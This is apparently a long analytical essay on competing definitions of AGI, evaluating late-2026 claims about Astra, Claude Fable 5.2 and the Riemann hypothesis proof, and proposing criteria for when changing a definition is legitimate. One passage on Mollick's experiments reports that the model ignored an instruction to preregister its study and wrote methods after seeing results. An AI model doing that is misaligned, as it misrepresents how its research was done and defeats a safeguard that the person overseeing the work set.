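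Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions. She said the charter favours economic productivity over qualities such as care and ethical judgement, and that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. She did not believe Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. But if there is no stable definition, it is just as hard to show that Astra isn't AGI.

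The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, assessed Astra against tests proposed over the decades, including Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. For Turing's game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

It also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The charter refers to "systems", so OpenAI could arguably count both models towards its definition, but that wouldn't support Brockman's suggestion that AGI had arrived with Astra.

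### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who had criticised GDPval-AA's use of AI judges, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch that autumn. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he asked whether it was AGI. Unlike Brockman, he began by defining AGI as a system that matches the majority of experts at "most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He acknowledged that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities were still too uneven.

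Mollick gave the model a variety of tasks. In one, he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games. All of this worked the first time.

Then Mollick asked the model for a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the business had any customers, because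 he worried that they would be paying for a poor service.

Mollick also asked the model for original research. It wrote a paper estimating that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but he did not consider it publishable. It ran to 182 pages because the model had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

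Mollick had also told the model to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods before seeing the results. The model did not publish its plans, and it wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. This is a more serious fault than the length, because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their methods to suit the answer.

These are impressive results across a wide range of work. But Mollick ended the business experiment before the model had to deal with customers, and nobody has fully checked the paper. Fable 5.2 also fell short of the standard at Epoch, where the judges have to use the work themselves.

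Some of the faults were hard to classify. Mollick had the model recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously difficult 1941 literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model could fix each problem within minutes once he complained, but it didn't find any of them on its own. He wasn't sure whether this was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a failure to explain what he wanted. Anyone scoring AI on "most intellectual tasks" will have the same difficulty.

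### A famous proof and a driving lesson

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude. Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since there was still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, whereas Musk's company has billions of hours of training data.

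The proof itself looks sound. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks the proof against basic axioms and looks for gaps in the logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

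Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran the check and knew of at least three others who had, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Within a week, Anthropic researchers had used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, then checked the shorter version with several tools and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

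By 30 November nobody had confirmed a serious error in the argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, but no independent mathematicians had reviewed all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, so it can't award the prize before the end of 2028.

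If the proof is correct, it shows that Claude, working with a specialist, can do extraordinary mathematics, but it doesn't establish superintelligence in the usual sense of intelligence beyond the best human minds in virtually every field. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but he also said he had discovered the proof while working with Claude.

The result does show how badly people can misjudge which tasks are hardest for machines. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues forecast that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2050. If a proof with a human collaborator counts, AI did so about 24 years early, while it still couldn't do the routine work of a small research institute. Chess followed a similar pattern, although Claude can do far more than Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

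LeCun's objection is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it compares how much practice a person and a machine need to learn the same skill. One person replied that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Chollet's definition would take that into account, but 17 years is only about 149,000 hours, including sleep, and a billion hours of driving data is more than 6,000 times as much.

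Another reply was that driverless taxis already carry passengers and drive better than people, whatever level anyone assigns them. This is a good argument that machines can do a taxi driver's job, at least in some places, but it doesn't help Musk much, because those cars don't run on the system that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Driving is also irrelevant to definitions like Mollick's, which count only what people do on a computer.

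### Super Intelligence by executive order

Two months earlier, on 29 September, President Trump had signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, which appeared on the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page, covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but not laws or documents that agencies had already issued. A week before signing it, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

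Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text of the order. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in the existing federal statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The federal definition of "Super Intelligence" therefore includes programs that recommend films and chess computers such as Deep Blue.

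The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects what today's systems can do. No new definition seems to have appeared. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the interim one on 6 December. The adviser may have met the deadline anyway, since the proposal goes to the president and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

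Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The State Department describes one programme as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence.

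Trump later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule could face a free-speech challenge. If the rule survived and kept the interim definition, a company whose software predicts umbrella sales might have to tell investors that it uses superintelligence.

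Turing predicted that people would come to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Federal employees now have to use a grander word than "thinking", so their use of it isn't evidence of what they believe.

### Applying the definitions

The strongest systems at the end of 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon. The newsletter thezvi quotes a user who found that Neon solved problems Fable 5.2 could not. Most of the evidence in the table comes from Fable 5.2 and Astra, and some from older models. "Undecidable" means either that the definition omits something a judge would need or that nobody has published the necessary measurement.

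| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, with five-minute conversations | Met | GPT-4.5, a much older model, passed for human in 73% of games |
| Nilsson: all ordinary jobs, done acceptably | Not met | Machines can't yet replace a roofer's helper |
| Gubrud: essentially any industrial or military work that needs a human mind | Not met | No model met Epoch's standard for its own office work |
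| Müller and Bostrom: most professions, as well as a typical person | Not met | Models fall short at office work, and many other professions are manual |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply than people | Not met | Models still make mistakes that Epoch would not accept from an employee |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not met | Models fall short of employees at Epoch and can't do most manual work |
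| OpenAI in 2019: expert mastery of more fields than any one person | Undecidable | Claude outpaced a specialist on one proof, but OpenAI never defined mastery |
| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | Undecidable | OpenAI didn't specify which humans, or smarter at what |
| OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as reported: ability to make about $100 billion in profit | Undecidable | The answer would depend on a sales forecast |
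| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level | Undecidable | GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons, but the paper doesn't specify which tasks count |
| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Undecidable | The Loebner contest has ended, and outsiders can't inspect the training data |
| Over 90% of the economic roles of 2025 | Not met | Manual jobs alone make up more than a tenth of those roles |
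| METR: the vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Not met | Models fall short on Epoch's much shorter tasks |
| Hinton: nearly all cognitive tasks | Not met | Models still fall short at planning and running experiments |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not met | Epoch would reject or return the models' research work |
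| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Undecidable | The project's latest score, as of August, was 57% for GPT-5 |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Not met | A teenager needs far less practice to learn to drive |
| ParrotRobot: AI earns more than half of GDP | Not met | Only about a quarter of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks |
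| Restrepo: all valuable work, given enough computing power | Not met | Nobody yet knows how to automate much manual work |
| Mollick: most intellectual tasks on a computer, as well as most experts | Not met | Mollick's own verdict is "almost" |
| The US order's interim definition of "Super Intelligence" | Met | Every AI system meets it |

The table has no row for Brockman's or Huang's claims because neither man gave a definition to apply. The Hendrycks score would be the easiest of the undecidable cases to resolve, since somebody only has to run the tests on a newer model. More testing won't resolve whether a model is "generally smarter than humans" until OpenAI explains what that phrase means.

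The charter's vague definition can still support a confident verdict when a system is far from meeting it, just as nobody needs an exact definition of "tall" to know that a toddler isn't. Epoch's results alone can't establish what AI can do across the economy, but they show that the best models still struggle with computer-based research and writing, which should suit them better than nursing or roofing.

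The charter's definition doesn't exclude manual work, and it requires a system to outperform humans, so a tie isn't enough. A system that needs a person to write a complete brief and check the result is also hardly "highly autonomous". GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval, had arguably met the definition by April only under a looser reading that ignores manual work, counts single tasks instead of whole jobs, and accepts a tie with a professional as success.

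## When changing a definition is legitimate

By the end of 2026 AI had passed the Turing test, but few people took that as proof of general intelligence. They may have learned that the test is easier than it looked, or they may have disliked the result. To tell which, it helps to work out how strongly passing originally counted as evidence of general intelligence, and what has changed since.

### What a pass is worth

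Suppose researchers use a test to find out whether an AI system is general, meaning that it has roughly human breadth of ability. How far a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier a general system is to pass than a narrow one. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

A pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by the ratio of two probabilities, that a general system would pass and that a narrow one would. If these are 0.9 and 0.05, the ratio is 18. Odds of 1 to 9 before the test, a 10% chance, then rise to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance.

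Then someone inspects the system and finds that it used a method that works just as well for narrow systems. The 0.05 should have been 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and the odds go back to 1 to 9. A less damaging discovery might raise the 0.05 only to 0.45. The ratio would then be 2 and the chance that the system is general would be 18%, so the pass would still be some evidence that the system is general.

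A revision is therefore sound if the ratio fell because someone learned something about how the system passed, and evasive if it fell only because the system passed.

The one exception is a test that someone already doubted, because a pass can be a reason to doubt it more. Suppose a sceptic thinks the test is equally likely to be easy, with narrow systems passing 90% of the time, or strict, with narrow systems passing 5% of the time. When a system passes, she should raise her estimate that the test is easy from 50% to 87%, but her estimate that the system is general from 10% to only 17%. This reasoning is sound, but it means she should have called the test weak evidence before anything passed it. If she called it strong evidence then, she can't claim that she already had these doubts.

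The same arithmetic applies to failures. If narrow and general systems are equally likely to pass a test, they are equally likely to fail it, so a failure isn't evidence either way. Dreyfus thought success on narrow problems was no sign of progress towards general intelligence, but he also emphasized how badly computers played chess. He could have combined the two arguments by saying that generally intelligent systems would nearly always play chess well, but that narrow systems can too. If general systems pass 90% of the time and narrow ones 50%, a pass raises the odds that a system is general from 1:9 to 1:5, while a failure lowers them to 1:45. The failure is much stronger evidence, but the pass is still weak evidence of general intelligence.

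Some disputes about moving goalposts may come from an ambiguity in the word "confirm". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains. Evidence confirms a claim incrementally if it makes the claim more probable than before, and absolutely if it raises the probability above some threshold. If passing a test raises the probability from 10% to 67%, the result confirms the claim incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 90%. So a person can consistently say that a result is strong evidence of AGI and that AGI probably hasn't been shown to exist yet.

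Nobody knows the real probabilities for chess or the Turing test, so this calculation can't settle an argument about either. It does show that the two sides should be arguing about how easily a narrow system could have done the same thing.

### Replacing a concept or changing the subject

The calculation assumes that people agree on what "general" means. When they don't, they may want to replace the concept as well as the test. Carnap called this explication. On his account, when an everyday concept is too vague for some purpose, people should replace it with one that is more exact, similar to the old one, fruitful (useful in theories) and, other things being equal, simple. The new concept doesn't have to agree with the old one in every case. For example, whales used to count as fish, but biologists reclassified them because the narrower concept of fish was more useful for research. There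 is no single correct replacement, so several can coexist for different purposes.

On this view, redefining AGI is legitimate if the new definition works better. Carnap noticed that many scientific concepts had developed from categories to comparisons to quantities, as "warm" led to "warmer than" and then to temperature in degrees. People who replace a yes-or-no question about AGI with levels, or with the fraction of tasks automated, are trying to do something similar.

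Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve the original problem and is only "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once stated precisely. Both arguments apply to AGI. We lose little if we stop asking whether a machine has "real" intelligence when nobody can say what would count. But the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on did change the subject, because it bore hardly any similarity to general intelligence, even though it was exact, fairly simple and perhaps useful for dividing up money.

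Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gives a reason to expect that people will keep disagreeing anyway. Gallie thought that disputes about some concepts, such as art and democracy, never end even though every side has respectable arguments. He imagined a continuous championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed and others on direction or spin, and each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over everyone else. Since nobody can bowl with speed alone, the supporters mostly disagree about how much weight each quality deserves.

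This closely resembles the argument about AGI. But a critic could say that the teams are playing different games, and that their supporters would stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie answered that the teams are playing the same game if they all developed their style by imitating the same exemplar, such as a great team of the past. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has an exemplar. Human beings are an obvious candidate, since nearly every definition compares machines with people. OpenAI's charter compares them by the work people do, Hendrycks and colleagues by mental abilities, and Chollet by how quickly they learn.

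If that is right, disagreement about AGI isn't a sign of bad faith. Gallie listed the "bold raising or sagacious lowering of its achievement-targets" among what might strengthen a team's claim. But supporters who say all year that speed matters most, then switch to spin when a faster team appears, have still changed their criterion to suit the result.

### Ad hoc excuses and spoiled measures

Scientists have a similar problem when a result contradicts a theory. In his 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that they can reasonably keep the theory and change another assumption, as long as the change leads to new predictions and some of them come true. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They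 calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. If they had said only that something undetectable was pulling on Uranus, the change would have been ad hoc, because it would have protected the theory without predicting anything else.

People who drop a test of general intelligence can meet the same standard. For example, if they say chess doesn't require general intelligence, it follows that a champion chess program may well be useless at everything else, as Deep Blue was. If they say only that Deep Blue didn't "really" think, it's hard to know what to check.

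Psychologists say that a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in a 1955 paper, "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines, a problem Aguilera Briones raises about the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues. A century of work on human tests helps different examiners get the same result, but it doesn't show that the tests measure the same property in a machine. This is a good reason to be wary of any test borrowed from people, but it applies equally before and after a machine passes.

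A test can also get worse with use. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to a broader claim, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Once an AI test is famous, developers train their models to do well on it, so a system that isn't general becomes more likely to pass even though the test hasn't changed. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 would therefore have been better evidence of generality in 2019 than it is now.

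### Five questions

These ideas suggest five questions to ask about anyone who changes a criterion for AGI.

1. Did they offer the old criterion as a proxy or as the thing itself? A proxy can turn out to be a bad one. But if someone defined AGI as passing a test, P(pass | not general) is zero, and a single pass settles the matter. They can still adopt a new definition, but they should admit that a machine has met the old one.
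2. Did they object before the result? An early objection can't be a reaction to the result.
3. Is there an independent reason for the change? It might be a discovery about how the system passed, or a prediction that later came true.
4. Do they concede what the system did show? Even a poor test measures something.
5. Do they still score old forecasts on the old wording? If someone predicted that no machine would do a thing by 2030 and one did, the forecast was wrong, even if the thing turned out to matter less than everyone thought.

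It is easier to judge whether a prediction came true if its wording is fixed in advance. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying precisely what that meant. Redwood Research wrote a more exact version that people could check later, and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. It also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

The questions apply to lowering a threshold as much as to raising one. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates the length of the tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time before it can automate coding. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was revising a proxy, and he said so publicly. But his reason was rather weak, since being impressed by a model is close to reacting to the result alone.

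### Applying the questions

The table applies the questions to six cases.

| Who changed what | Proxy or the thing itself? | Objection before the result? | Independent reason? | Concedes what was shown? | Old wording still scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, on chess | Proxy | No | Yes: Deep Blue could do nothing else | Yes | Yes: he said he had been wrong |
| People who no longer accept the Turing test | A replacement question for Turing, a proxy for most others | Block and Searle did; others vary | Yes: the interrogators mostly made small talk | Some do | Yes, in Kapor's bet with Kurzweil |
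| OpenAI and Microsoft, on the AGI clause | The thing itself | Some Microsoft executives had doubts | Yes: the wording was too vague to apply | Nobody had claimed AGI under the contract | No: nobody will rule on it |
| Artificial Analysis, on GDPval-AA's human anchor | Proxy | GDPval's designers had suggested replacing the human baseline | Probably: steadier ratings | The new scale doesn't show the models' lead over people | No |
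| The ARC Prize Foundation, on new versions of ARC-AGI | Proxy | Yes | Yes: developers could train on similar puzzles | Yes | Yes: each version keeps its own scores |
| Brockman, on Astra and the "AGI era" | The charter's definition was the thing itself | Altman had doubts by 2023 | He gave none | He didn't say whether Astra met the charter | No |

The ARC Prize Foundation does best. Hofstadter comes close because he had a good reason to change his mind and admitted that his guess was wrong. He had not objected beforehand, but a sceptic can be honest without foreseeing everything.

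The companies do worse, but for different reasons. OpenAI and Microsoft had a good reason to remove the clause, and also having a commercial reason doesn't count against them. But removing it ended any chance of an official ruling on a definition that had lasted, in one form or another, for seven years. Artificial Analysis did something similar to a lesser degree, and could fix it by publishing a human score on the new scale.

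Brockman's suggestion that the AGI era had begun is the clearest failure, because he neither applied OpenAI's published definition nor explained why not. A critic who called AGI a fuzzy idea and then announced that Astra wasn't AGI would have failed in the same way. Gary Marcus avoided this because he and Miles Brundage had already published their ten tasks.

Someone can do well on these questions and still be wrong. Searle objected to both chess and the Turing test in advance and never changed his criterion. But he required consciousness, and in his view a machine was about as likely to pass any such test without it as with it, so he couldn't use either a pass or a failure as evidence.

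A reason for changing a definition can also be independent of the test result and still be weak. In February 2026 Epoch AI argued that GDPval was a flawed guide to automation, because models had reached the human baseline while AI's economic effects remained muted. Those effects are separate evidence from the models' scores. But GDPval was five months old and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the effects would probably have been muted even if the test had been perfect. The models' failures at Epoch's own office work that autumn are much better evidence that tests of single tasks leave something out.

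### Evasion or learning

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, describes the AI effect as a "Great Cycle of AI Milestones". Each time a program passes a test, people understand how it works, decide that the test never required intelligence, and propose a new one.

The best case that changing the definition is evasion has three parts. First, engineers can explain, at least in outline, how any program works, so if an explanation is enough to disqualify a program, no machine will ever qualify. Second, the revisions nearly always go against the machines, but if people were making honest mistakes about tests, they should sometimes find that a pass meant more than they had thought. Third, people who have withdrawn five tests in a row should doubt the sixth before a machine passes it, yet they tend to propose new tests as confidently as the old ones.

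The point about explanations, which McDermott made about Deep Blue, is right. Learning how a program works lowers the likelihood ratio only if it shows that a narrow system could use the same method.

The argument that the revisions all go one way is weaker. People mostly re-examine the tests that machines have passed, and machines tend to pass the ones with shortcuts first. Nobody has to withdraw a test that turns out harder than expected. Second Thoughts observes that progress on chess and the bar exam often beat expectations, while progress on self-driving cars kept falling short. A list of withdrawn tests leaves out cases like self-driving cars.

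The complaint about overconfidence is harder to answer. A person who has learned from five bad tests should acknowledge that the sixth might have a shortcut too, and treat a pass as weaker evidence from the start.

The argument that changing a definition reflects learning depends on how specific the lessons were. Some abilities tend to occur together in people, but new cases keep emerging of machines that have one without another. Second Thoughts points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Someone who now thinks that passing the exam is a less reliable sign of other abilities in a machine than in a law graduate has learned this from the evidence.

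Some of the lessons also led to predictions, as Lakatos would have wanted. In January 2026 Cotra attributed AI agents' failures on long, open-ended projects to weak memory and an inability to learn on the job. If she was right, better scores on short tasks wouldn't be enough to make a model a good employee. In November, none of the models Epoch tested met its standard for employees.

This is a good defence of revising tests, but it doesn't justify every revision, because people can use a true lesson as an excuse. Those who have learned something should be able to say what would now change their minds, as Chollet and Marcus have. Saying only that a machine isn't "really" intelligent doesn't meet that standard.

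### Dated definitions and outside judges

The easiest remedy is to put a date and version number on every definition. Aguilera Briones recommends that authors state the threshold in advance, keep a record of changes, and apply each change only to later results. Old results should also remain interpretable. ARC-AGI gets only a middling mark for this because scores on its first and second versions aren't comparable, even though the foundation announced and justified the change.

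Dates matter more for tests based on work than for most others. Second Thoughts considered measuring AI by what share of the open requests for improvements to public software projects it could handle. But AI would soon deal with the requests it could handle, leaving only those it couldn't, so the share would always be close to zero. The essay calls such milestones "self-polluting". A fixed list of old requests would avoid this, but the solutions might end up in the models' training data, which is Goodhart's problem again. Testers can limit both problems by running the old and new versions of a test side by side for a while to show how their scores relate.

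Another remedy is to have outsiders judge the definition and whoever applies it. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. It rates a definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether people could test it and agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth;
- whether it says if the system must be autonomous;
- whether it says whom or what to compare the system with;
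- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who can change the definition. There is no overall score because a single number would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

The definition in OpenAI's charter gets a "partial" rating on all five criteria. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet do best, each with three "high" ratings and two "partial" ones. Aguilera Briones also applied the procedure to the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks.

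These ratings come from one person, who also chose the definitions, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this, as well as a professional interest in the procedure's success. The audit is probably more useful because it relies on facts that anyone can look up. In 2019, it would have shown that OpenAI wrote the definition in its contract, would decide whether that definition had been met, and stood to gain from the decision.

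Outside judges need a definition to apply, as the expert panel of October 2025 showed. They may also come too late for people who relied on the old wording. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them, but a government that had copied the definition into its own rules would have had no say. Aguilera Briones therefore wants countries to be able to examine and contest the definitions they import.

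### Cotra's separate milestones

Cotra would rather stop arguing about AGI and forecast something more concrete. She proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems and robots would have to mine quartz, make chips, build data centres and repair the equipment. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

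This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since an AI capable of running a power plant can't do so if people never gave it the robots. Cotra considers that an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thinks the milestone is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee believes it might never happen.

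In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra splits the path to such a system into stages. She warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the forecast. Her three thresholds apply to any sector of the economy:

- Adequacy is when machines can produce something without any people, however badly.
- Parity is when losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
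- Supremacy is when removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner is now only a burden to a computer.

Suppose a laboratory's output is 100, and it would fall to 20 without people and to 10 without AI. The laboratory has passed parity, because losing the AI would reduce its output by 90 and losing the people would reduce it by only 80. But parity is still a long way from full automation, since the laboratory would lose four-fifths of its output without people.

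The adequacy standard resolves the combine harvester problem. Machines now do most of the farm work that people did in 1800, but if every farmer and farm worker stopped working, the harvest would fall to zero. Farming therefore has not reached even the lowest adequacy threshold, although an automation fraction measured on the 1800 basket of tasks would be 67%.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips and power plants, giving six milestones. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked to learn that it already had. Her uncertainty shows the scheme's main weakness, which is that nobody will actually remove all the researchers to test it. People will have to estimate the result, and they can argue about the estimate just as they argue about AGI, although they would at least be arguing about the same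 hypothetical experiment.

### Giving up the milestone

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI has no threshold everyone would notice, and that its effects will depend on decades of work by the businesses and institutions that adopt it. If a company declares that it has built AGI, they say, nobody else has a reason to act differently.

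They think every kind of definition fails. One based on how a system works inside is too hard to check. One based on benchmarks encourages developers to build systems that score well but may not be useful. One based on economic impact, like the charter's, describes the world rather than the system, so they call testing for it in a laboratory a "category error". For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it experiment on people. People could therefore tell only in hindsight that a system was AGI.

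AI Snake Oil is right that an announcement like Brockman's gives nobody a reason to act, but its objection to laboratory tests of work goes too far. A test can't show that a system will transform medicine, but it can show that the system makes fatal errors in one case out of 50, which a hospital would want to know before adopting it. Judging a system only after its effects appear also doesn't help a government that wants a warning. AI Snake Oil partly accepts this, since it recommends early warning systems for self-improving AI, though it says definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement anyway.

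Whether it is honest to give up AGI as a milestone depends on who does it. Narayanan and Kapoor were not selling AGI and gave their reasons in public. Altman has also played down the term, and he may well be right, but OpenAI publicly defined AGI in 2018 and promised to build it. The company can drop the term for future plans and still report how its models measure against its published definition.
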